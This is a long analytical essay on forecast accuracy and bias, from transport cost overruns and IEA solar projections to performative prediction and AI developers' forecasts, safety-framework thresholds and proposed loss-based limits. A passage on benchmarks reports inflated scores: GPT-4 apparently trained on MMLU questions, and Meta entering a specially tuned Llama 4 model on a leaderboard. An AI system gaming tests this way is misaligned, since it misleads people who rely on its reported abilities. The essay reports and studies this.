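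Cost estimates are more accurate for roads than for railways, and this difference is more useful for identifying motives. American cities compete for a limited pot of federal money for public transport, while most highway money reaches the states through a formula, so road planners gain less from a low estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation, and railways may also be harder to build.

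According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui said that no evidence supported delusion and deception as the main causes of cost overruns, and called the research "akin to being fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) responded in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* by defending the use of consistent baselines and complete data. This defence supports their figures for the size of the overruns more than their account of the motives. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) is more moderate than the 2002 article, arguing that deliberate misstatement is likely to dominate in large, political projects but that honest bias is likely to play a part too.

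### The IEA's defence

The IEA's main answer to its critics is that it was not making a forecast. Its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) defines the Current Policies Scenario as one in which governments adopt no policies beyond those firmly in place in August 2026. The Stated Policies Scenario also includes concrete proposals and official strategies. Journalists often ignore the distinction between a scenario and a forecast, and Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* criticises headlines that presented the 2025 Current Policies Scenario as a prediction.

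This defence has some force. In 2008 China's target for solar capacity in 2020 was 1.8 GW, and by the end of 2016 the target had risen to 105 GW. A 2008 projection that held Chinese policy constant was bound to be far too low, but it could still have been correct about what existing policy would deliver.

But the IEA's figures were also low when it assumed stronger policies. In 2019 it calculated that the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India would together add only about 120 GW a year up to 2030 even if they did more to limit climate change and air pollution. In its 2022 scenario for reaching net zero emissions, worldwide additions peaked at 657 GW in 2040, only slightly more than the world added in 2025.

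The agency also publishes forecasts, separately from its scenarios, and these were too low as well. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) found that the agency's forecast of wind and solar growth for 2021 had risen by nearly 40% in a year. Gabbatiss's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (2022) reported that by December 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier. The IEA plausibly attributed the latest increase to new policies, but a forecaster who has to raise a forecast every year should start to allow for the next increase in advance.

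Conservative modelling explains the IEA's underestimates of solar better than a bias towards fossil fuels, which some critics suspect. Changes in policy added to the error. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that projections by Greenpeace, which has the opposite sympathies, also fell short, and this is evidence against bias being the main cause. The IEA itself describes the Current Policies Scenario as generally cautious about how fast new technologies spread.

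### Independent fiscal bodies

Some governments have tried to improve budget forecasts by taking them away from ministers. In Chile, independent panels of experts estimate the long-run trends used to judge whether a deficit is temporary. Frankel credits these institutions, created in 2000, with keeping Chile's forecasts free of optimism even in booms, so that the country saved money before the 2008 recession.

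The evidence is weaker than that account suggests. Frankel's Chilean data start in 1977, so the good average includes many years before the panels existed. The price of copper, Chile's main export, also rose strongly from 2003, which would have made almost any earlier budget forecast look cautious. An earlier study of American forecasts is consistent with Frankel's conclusion. It found the White House's economic forecasts less accurate than those of the Congressional Budget Office, which does not answer to the president.

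Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the official forecasts that the Treasury had previously made. This removed the most obvious political motive for biased forecasts, but the OBR still repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover towards its rate before the financial crisis, and had to lower that forecast in 2017 and again in 2025. Its charts of successive productivity forecasts resemble the IEA's solar charts, except that the OBR's forecasts were too high. Independence reduces political pressure on forecasters but does little to correct a mistaken assumption that most economists share.

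### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg recommends reference-class forecasting, in which the planner chooses a class of similar completed projects, finds out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match.

Railways in the 2002 data had an average cost overrun of 45%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. If engineers estimate that a railway will cost $1 billion, the expected cost is therefore $1.45 billion. A government that wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would need about $1.77 billion if overruns followed a normal distribution. Extreme overruns are more common than a normal distribution implies, so a planner should use the recorded overruns directly.

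British planners have had to add allowances for optimism to their estimates since the early 2000s, and TransportXtra credits Flyvbjerg's research with shaping the government's approach. The allowances are not always large enough. The 2013 budget for the High Speed 2 railway was £42.6 billion, including £14.4 billion for contingencies, but costs rose so much that the government cancelled much of the line in 2023. Because the method is based on averages, one failure does not refute it, but this one shows that the method gives little assurance about the cost of an unusual project.

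People may also adjust their behavior to the allowance. A promoter who knows that the government will add 45% can submit a lower estimate, and contractors may spend whatever the larger budget permits. Some of the planners Wachs interviewed said they underestimated costs to discourage such waste. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject this excuse, because a false estimate can lead a government to build the wrong project.

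### Reviews of past errors

Forecasters can only correct a bias if someone has measured it. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) regularly publishes reviews of its own forecast errors. Flyvbjerg and Bester found no statistical agency that collected estimates and outcomes for public works, so they had to assemble their data project by project.

Outsiders have checked official solar forecasts against results. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has repeatedly updated a chart comparing the IEA's projections with actual installations. The agency has defended its method and raised its figures, but the shape of its projections has changed less. Cremieux reports that the central scenario in the 2026 *Outlook* again shows roughly flat annual additions, near 600 GW a year until 2040.

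The IEA's latest real forecast is similar. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) gives almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, more than three-quarters of it solar, or roughly 600 GW of solar a year. Chinese installations are falling, so that may be reasonable or even too high. Critics who assume that the IEA must be too low again are extrapolating from its past errors, which may not continue.

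### Which lessons apply to AI

Most of the AI forecasters whom Benjamin Todd scored guessed too low, as the IEA did, while company leaders guessed slightly too high, as the railway promoters did. Anyone who had lowered every AI forecast in early 2025, as one might lower a railway forecast, would have made most of them less accurate.

A government budget office that leaves AI out of a thirty-year forecast is following a convention, as the IEA did when its current-policy projections assumed no new solar policies. The office can defend its figure as a baseline, but it should also publish a version with faster productivity growth and another with lower income from wages, so that ministers do not mistake the baseline for a prediction.

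Reference-class forecasting is most useful for AI's physical infrastructure. A data centre is a large construction project that needs land, power and a grid connection, and planners can compare its budget and opening date with those of completed data centres. The transport figures are a poor substitute for those records, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues had too little data to tell whether private projects overrun as much as public ones.

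There is no comparable reference class for AI capabilities. Hundreds of railways have opened, but no transition to AI that can do most human work has been completed. The measures of AI capability also keep changing as tests become too easy for new models, whereas a gigawatt of solar capacity meant the same thing in 2018 as in 2025. An independent forecasting body for AI would have less access to evidence than Chile's panels did, because copper prices are public, while much of the best evidence about frontier models is held inside the companies, where only staff and a few outside assessors can see it.

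AI forecasters have one advantage over railway planners because they find out much sooner whether they were right. They can score a forecast of next year's models within months, so a forecaster who makes the same error three years in a row has had plenty of chances to correct it.

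## How a published forecast changes what it predicts

Comparing a forecast with the result is a fair test only if publishing the forecast did little to change the result. Forecasts of rail traffic roughly meet this condition, because few passengers read a planner's estimate before they buy a ticket, but warnings about a bank, an epidemic or a dangerous AI system do not, because people who hear them can act on them.

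### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast starts out false and comes true because people believe it. The sociologist Merton (1948) named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with an invented story about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its debts, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals ruin it. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where a prediction about Halley's comet does not affect the comet's orbit.

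He also described two countries that believe war is inevitable. Each sees the other's defensive weapons as a threat and builds more of its own, until the expectation of war helps cause a war. An AI race could develop the same way.

A self-defeating forecast fails because people believe it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts that a road will be quiet. Drivers then switch to that road and fill it.

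A forecast that a bank will fail may come true because the bank was already insolvent, rather than because people believed the forecast. To tell these cases apart, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He reviews research on American banks and finds that runs in the panic of 1893 apparently forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time. But he finds little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail for good. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived.

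### Why accuracy can misjudge the forecaster

Merton warned of a "reign of error", in which a false prophet cites events as proof of having been right all along. Whoever started the rumour that the bank was insolvent would seem to have predicted its failure correctly, even though the rumour caused it.

A good forecaster can have a bad track record if people act on the forecasts. Suppose an epidemiologist predicts 10,000 deaths, the government closes schools and offices in response, and 1,000 people die. The forecast looks ten times too high, although it may have been correct about what would have happened without the closures. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses disease forecasts to make the same point.

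*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because the treatment has side effects. The hospital uses a statistical model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy had helped these patients most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, and the model becomes even better at distinguishing patients who will survive for six months from those who won't.

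A useful model can also seem to get worse, because if doctors give an effective drug to the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of those patients fall ill. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might therefore keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in their simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, and so was useless for the doctors' decisions.

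Their example is hypothetical, but the lesson also applies to public warnings. Judging a warning requires estimating what would have happened without it, for instance by comparing regions that received it with similar regions that did not. Forecasters can help by stating in advance what they expect both if people act and if nobody does.

### When a correct public forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two papers challenged this argument in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts. In the other, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog.

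Their question was whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction in advance. Let p be the published probability of an event, and let f(p) be its actual probability once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if:

p = f(p)

A solution to this equation is called a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that one must exist if p and f(p) both lie in a closed interval, such as 0 to 1, and f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. At p = 0 the actual probability cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it. So if f is continuous, the two must be equal for at least one value of p.

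For example, suppose companies are more likely to adopt a new technical standard if they expect others to adopt it, and the chance of its success is:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If an event's probability is 0.3 plus half the published forecast, a forecaster who publishes 0.3 will be wrong, because the forecast raises the probability to 0.45. Publishing 0.45 raises it to 0.525. The only correct forecast is the solution to p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which is p = 0.6. The forecaster could also approach 0.6 by trial and error, since each revision halves the remaining gap.

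Now suppose a regulator will restrict a product as soon as the published risk of a serious accident reaches 0.5.

| Published risk | Regulator's response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | 0.8 |
| 0.49 | None | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | Restricts the product | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | Restricts the product | 0.1 |

No single public forecast is correct, because the regulator does nothing if the forecast is below 0.5, which makes the actual risk 0.8, and restricts the product if the forecast is 0.5 or higher, which makes the risk 0.1. The 1954 result does not apply because the actual risk jumps when the forecast reaches 0.5. The forecaster can still tell the truth by publishing both risks and saying which action by the regulator leads to each.

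If the regulator responded more gradually, a correct forecast would exist, but the forecaster might not find it. Suppose the regulator tightens its restrictions steadily as the published risk goes from 0.4 to 0.6, so that the actual risk falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.1. The correct forecast is about 0.49. A forecaster who starts at 0.48 and then always publishes the actual risk that followed the previous forecast will publish 0.52, then 0.38, then 0.8, and then alternate between 0.1 and 0.8 forever.

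Economists still disagree about how much the 1954 result matters in practice. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct forecast. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think human reactions are rarely continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even where a correct prediction exists, forecasters could calculate it only if they knew how people would respond, including how many would believe the forecast. The 1954 papers therefore refute the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but they give forecasters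 little practical help.

An event can also have several correct forecasts. Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published chance of failure is 10% or less, and the actual chance is then 2%. If the published chance is 60% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the actual chance is 95%. Forecasts of 2% and 95% would therefore both be correct. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecaster whom everybody believes can make a correct public forecast even if they couldn't predict the outcome privately. An analyst in that position partly chooses the outcome, and the accuracy of their forecasts can't show whether they chose well.

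### Stable forecasts and good outcomes

Machine learning researchers call this effect performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it considers likely to default. The higher payments make them more likely to default.

A prediction model is called *stable* if it is the best fit to the data people produce after it comes into use. Suppose a bank predicts that 20% of a group of borrowers will default and charges them a high interest rate, and 20% do default. The bank has no reason to change its forecast. But perhaps only 12% would have defaulted if it had predicted 10% and charged less. That forecast would have been slightly too low, but eight more borrowers in every hundred would have repaid.

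Companies often retrain a model on fresh data when it becomes less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react mildly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If people react too strongly, the model may never stabilize, just as the forecaster kept alternating between 0.1 and 0.8.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since its users see only data that agree with it. They also distinguish learning from steering, both of which can improve accuracy. A video service can learn what its viewers like, or steer them towards videos whose appeal is easier to predict, though viewers may not want to be steered. A stable model can also be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that some methods for finding stable models can end up with the least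 accurate model available.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to cases where the response jumps, as the regulator's did at 0.5. He proved that a forecaster who may choose between forecasts at random can always achieve calibration, to any desired precision, and can learn to do so from data. In the regulator's case, the forecaster could publish 0.499 with probability 4/7 and 0.5 with probability 3/7. The average forecast would be almost exactly 0.5, and accidents would happen half the time.

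The regulator would still be foolish to rely on such a forecaster. Its decision to restrict the product would depend on chance, and the average risk would be 0.5. If the forecaster always published 0.5, the regulator would act every time and the risk would be 0.1. That forecast would be wrong by 40 percentage points, but it would be far better for the public if the restrictions imposed little burden. Perdomo himself concludes that calibration is too weak a goal when forecasts influence events.

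### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known forecast that an industry adopted as a goal. It began as an observation by Gordon Moore. In 1975 he revised the expected pace from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

A target was useful because no company could make a better chip alone. Each needed new machines, materials and design software from other companies, which had to start work years in advance and would lose money if the rest were late. With a shared schedule, each supplier knew what to have ready and when. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s, so that companies, investors and governments could plan research together. Mollick (2006) describes the resulting loop, in which companies based production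 goals on the law and made it look more reliable by meeting them.

In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind its competitors. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes a later remark from *IEEE Spectrum*, in which Moore said he had become more comfortable with the name "Moore's law" once the law "almost drove" the industry instead of just recording its progress.

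It is less certain that chips would have improved more slowly without the law. The trend was almost thirty years old when the association published its 1994 roadmap. Farmer and Lafond's data also include industrial chemicals whose costs fell for decades without a famous law as a target. Mollick thinks the praise for Moore's law doesn't match its actual performance. In *Understanding Moore's Law*, Moore himself notes how loosely people came to use the term, which makes the law look more successful than it was. Still, the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) argues that economic institutions helped make the technical achievements possible and transformed how the industry organised its research. Most plausibly, the target helped companies coordinate and kept pressure on them, within limits set by physics and money.

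Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what is happening, as when depositors in a bank run think they are reacting to a bank that was already failing. Moore's law does not quite fit this definition, because chip engineers knew that their own efforts kept the curve going. In this respect the law was more like the convention of driving on the left in Britain, which people follow because they expect others to follow it.

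The industry's international roadmap ended in 2016. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the final edition no longer centred research plans on Moore's law. Under a strategy called "More than Moore", the needs of applications such as smartphones, data centres and AI would guide chip design.

Chips kept improving after that. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip had about 15 billion transistors in 2016 and its 2024 successor had 208 billion, a doubling roughly every two years. But the newer chip is two pieces of silicon joined together, and counting only one piece, the doubling time was nearly three years. These figures don't show how much the roadmap had mattered, since the difficulty of shrinking transistors was part of the reason the industry abandoned it, and demand for AI then gave companies a new reason to spend.

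### Whether AI capability curves are becoming targets

Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI already influence AI development. In their view, optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make people complacent. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. AI developers have no public, industry-wide roadmap for capabilities like the one chip makers had, so evidence of an effect would have to come from how developers behave.

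METR's switch to new tasks in January 2026 offers a good test of whether developers use its curve as a target, because the switch shortened the estimated doubling time although no model had become more capable. If developers do use the curve this way, some should have raised their internal goals or brought forward their release dates soon afterwards. Researchers could check this if companies gave them access to dated plans and budgets. A company might also have made these changes because it treated the new estimate as better information about its rivals, so researchers would need to look at the reasons recorded in the plans.

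Another sign would be progress that stays unusually close to the published line, because companies that were behind would push harder to catch up while the leader could delay a release. So far, though, time horizons have grown much faster than METR's first published trend. Developers were evidently not content to keep up with that trend, although each may still have been trying to beat the latest score.

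A chip maker that met its goal under Moore's law had put more components on a chip, but an AI developer can raise a benchmark score without making its model much more useful. The benchmark case is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes Goodhart's law from the related idea of performative prediction, since a forecast can change events without anyone trying to meet it.

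Sarma and colleagues give several examples of inflated scores. When researchers removed one answer option from questions in MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

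Researchers could therefore compare progress on public benchmarks with progress on secret tasks and in ordinary work. If only the public scores rose quickly, developers would probably be aiming at the tests. Naam found a growing gap between METR's time horizons and agents' real work. Aiming at the tests could explain that gap, but a simpler explanation is that AI is improving faster on tidy, checkable tasks than on messy ones.

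The closest parallel to the chip roadmaps may be in the supply of computing power. Power companies, chip factories and data-centre builders have to invest years before AI developers need what they provide. If they believe a forecast of rapid progress, they will build enough for it to happen. If they believe a forecast of slow progress, a shortage may slow AI down. Either forecast could therefore turn out to be correct, like the 2% and 95% forecasts for the bank. One could test this by checking whether suppliers changed their orders after influential forecasts, and whether AI progress later changed with the supply.

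Forecasts of dangerous AI could also defeat themselves. If governments and developers slowed down because they had read *AI 2027*, its dates would prove too early, and critics might wrongly count that against the forecast. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but judging them will still require a record of what governments and developers did and an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without those actions.

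## What AI developers' forecasts about themselves are worth

An AI developer's forecast of what its models will do in 2028 can be better informed than an outsider's and still deserve less trust. The developer sees the models' results months before anyone else. But unlike an epidemiologist predicting deaths, it has some control over the outcome, because it decides how much to spend on the models. It may also be selling shares to people who believe the forecast.

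### What developers know and what they gain

Anthropic's staff had better figures on their own progress than outsiders did. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of at most 1.3 in 2026, but TheZvi points out that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The estimate in the document for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR estimated 1.9, and Infobae reports that this was higher because METR included unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

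Impressions from inside a company are much less reliable than its measurements. Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because one person working faster does not speed up the company by the same amount. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier METR experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though they believed they had worked 20% faster.

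Developers also gain from what they predict. A forecast of powerful AI within two years helps a company raise money and gives governments a reason to listen to it. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, while it was publicly warning about the speed of AI. Recruitment matters too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by TheZvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

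Other forecasts help a company avoid rules, because a government can wait if dangerous abilities are far off or still unclear. Amodei recalls that Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because they would produce evidence for more precise rules later. He now thinks the risks have arrived and wants binding regulation, which does not fit the theory that developers always forecast whatever will keep regulators away. A suspicious reader could answer that a large company can afford strict rules more easily than a small rival can. Almost any forecast serves some interest, so it is more useful to examine particular claims.

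### Separating knowledge, interest and control

One can test a developer's knowledge by comparing its past forecasts with those of an outsider who only extended the public trend. If the developer repeatedly did better on questions it could not influence, it probably knew something useful.

A company's self-interest is easiest to detect by comparing what it tells different audiences. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic cited the essay to the White House and said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. AI had improved in the meantime, so the change may have been honest. But the forecast Anthropic gave officials left out the possibility of a long delay, and in the same submission it asked the government to help provide the AI industry with far more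 electricity.

Control requires a conditional forecast. Suppose a company gives itself a 60% chance of building an automated researcher by a certain date. It thinks there is an 80% chance that it can pay for a new data centre. It puts its chance of success at 70% with the data centre and 20% without it:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%

An outsider might accept both technical estimates but give the company only a 50% chance of finding the money, which would make the outsider's forecast 45%. The two would disagree only about finance, which a banker may know more about than an AI researcher. Publishing the 60% forecast could also attract the missing investors, which is the kind of feedback the fixed-point argument deals with.

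Companies can also control what counts as success. A developer that never defined an "automated researcher" can announce one whenever it likes.

### Dated claims and their results

The most important dated claim is in Anthropic's submission to the White House (2025), sent on 6 March. Anthropic defined powerful AI as having "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines", including engineering, mathematics, computer science and biology, and the ability to "navigate all interfaces available to a human doing digital work today". The definition also required systems to reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, as a very capable employee would, and to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through existing digital connections.

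In early December 2026 the forecast still has a few months to run. The best evidence for it comes from mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems that most researchers expected to remain open for decades. The same level is harder to show in most other disciplines. Models can work for days, but METR's time horizon of 27 hours means they fail about half of tasks that long, and an employee with that record would not seem very capable. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

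AI systems therefore only partly meet Anthropic's definition. If they fully meet it a year late, the company's forecast will still have been much closer than that of the AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The definition doesn't specify a test or a judge, so people will probably dispute whether it has been met, whatever the outcome.

Other claims have had mixed results. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the industry. In October Amodei replied that it was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, where the company had much more control over the outcome.

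OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. In June he predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026. In October he announced internal goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, but said OpenAI might completely fail to meet them.

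Co-founder Shane Legg has the longest forecasting record at Google DeepMind. In 2011 he published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI with a mean of 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then. Google didn't buy the company until 2014, so its present interests can't explain the date he gave in 2011, though as a founder of a young AI company he had his own reasons to sound optimistic.

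| Claim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Wrong for the industry |
| Altman: agents materially change companies' output in 2025 | Too early: people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI help at the end of the year |
| Altman: systems find new insights in 2026 | Right, above all in mathematics |
| Altman: AI research intern by September 2026 | Date has passed, but he gave no test |
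| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly met, still open |
| Altman: full AI researcher by March 2028 | Open; OpenAI reports strong progress |
| Legg: even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |

The table is a small selection of well-known claims, so it can't provide a success rate. It fits Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and suggests they were more accurate about what models could do than about how quickly other companies would use them.

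Many of AI developers' warnings cannot be proved wrong. In September 2026 Amodei said that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors, is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Such warnings may be sensible, but without a probability, nobody can credit Anthropic if the damage occurs or correct it if nothing happens.

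### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind described itself in two rather different ways in the autumn of 2026. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported the company's finding that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

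In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may need to automate more research just to maintain its present pace. If new ideas become harder to find each year, AI could do much of the work while the index keeps rising in a straight line. Progress may also have sped up after October.

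The two statements also suit different purposes, since steady progress reassures regulators and AI that improves itself makes a product line sound impressive. That doesn't prove that either statement was slanted. Google could settle much of the question by publishing its index with the date it finished each model, including unreleased ones. Unreleased models made a large difference to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

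### Forecasts in safety frameworks

Developers rely on forecasts of their own progress most directly in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A company that tests a model in January will usually have improved it by July, so it needs to allow for progress between tests.

Suppose a dangerous ability grows as fast as METR's time horizon. At the old doubling time of seven months, it would grow 1.8-fold between six-monthly tests, so the company could set its alarm at 55% of the dangerous level. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ability would grow 3.2-fold between tests and go from 55% to the dangerous level in about three months. The company would have to test twice as often or lower the alarm to 31%.

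Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months, with a margin to cover a sixfold increase. The October 2024 version allowed up to six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments, but called for staff to forecast informally whether further training would change the results before the next assessment. The third version, from February 2026, introduced public risk reports every three to six months.

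Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses an *alert threshold*, a test result indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress becomes too fast for the threshold to give enough warning, the company may test more often or change the threshold. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 ties testing to each new frontier model more than to the calendar. One sign of the framework's highest level of AI self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

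A forecast can trigger safeguards before a test does. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level for biological risk. In July it applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. This was prudent, but it doesn't show that the forecast was correct, because OpenAI itself decided how to classify the model.

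The same party usually makes the forecast, sets the threshold and interprets the result. In Anthropic's 2024 policy, the highest threshold for AI research covered an "observed or projected" speed-up that would fit two years of average progress into one. The word "projected" means that a forecast alone could cross it. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding from her reading of METR's review and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

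METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's 2024 definition used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Whether a company has to act can therefore depend on the baseline, so companies should choose it before they see the data.

### Who chooses the yardstick

Developers spent the end of 2026 arguing about what to measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. In natural logarithms, log-perplexity is:

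L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers also call L the *loss*. A lower loss is better, and e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gave to the right token.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so the typical probability rose from 37% to 40%. At a loss of about 0.76 (47%), a model began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50%), though he does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could bring a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining, the first stage of training, as soon as 2027.

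OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He did not specify the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to improve safety and security. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

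Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it had serious drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns through later reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

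| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that such a limit would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could look for better training methods in the meantime.

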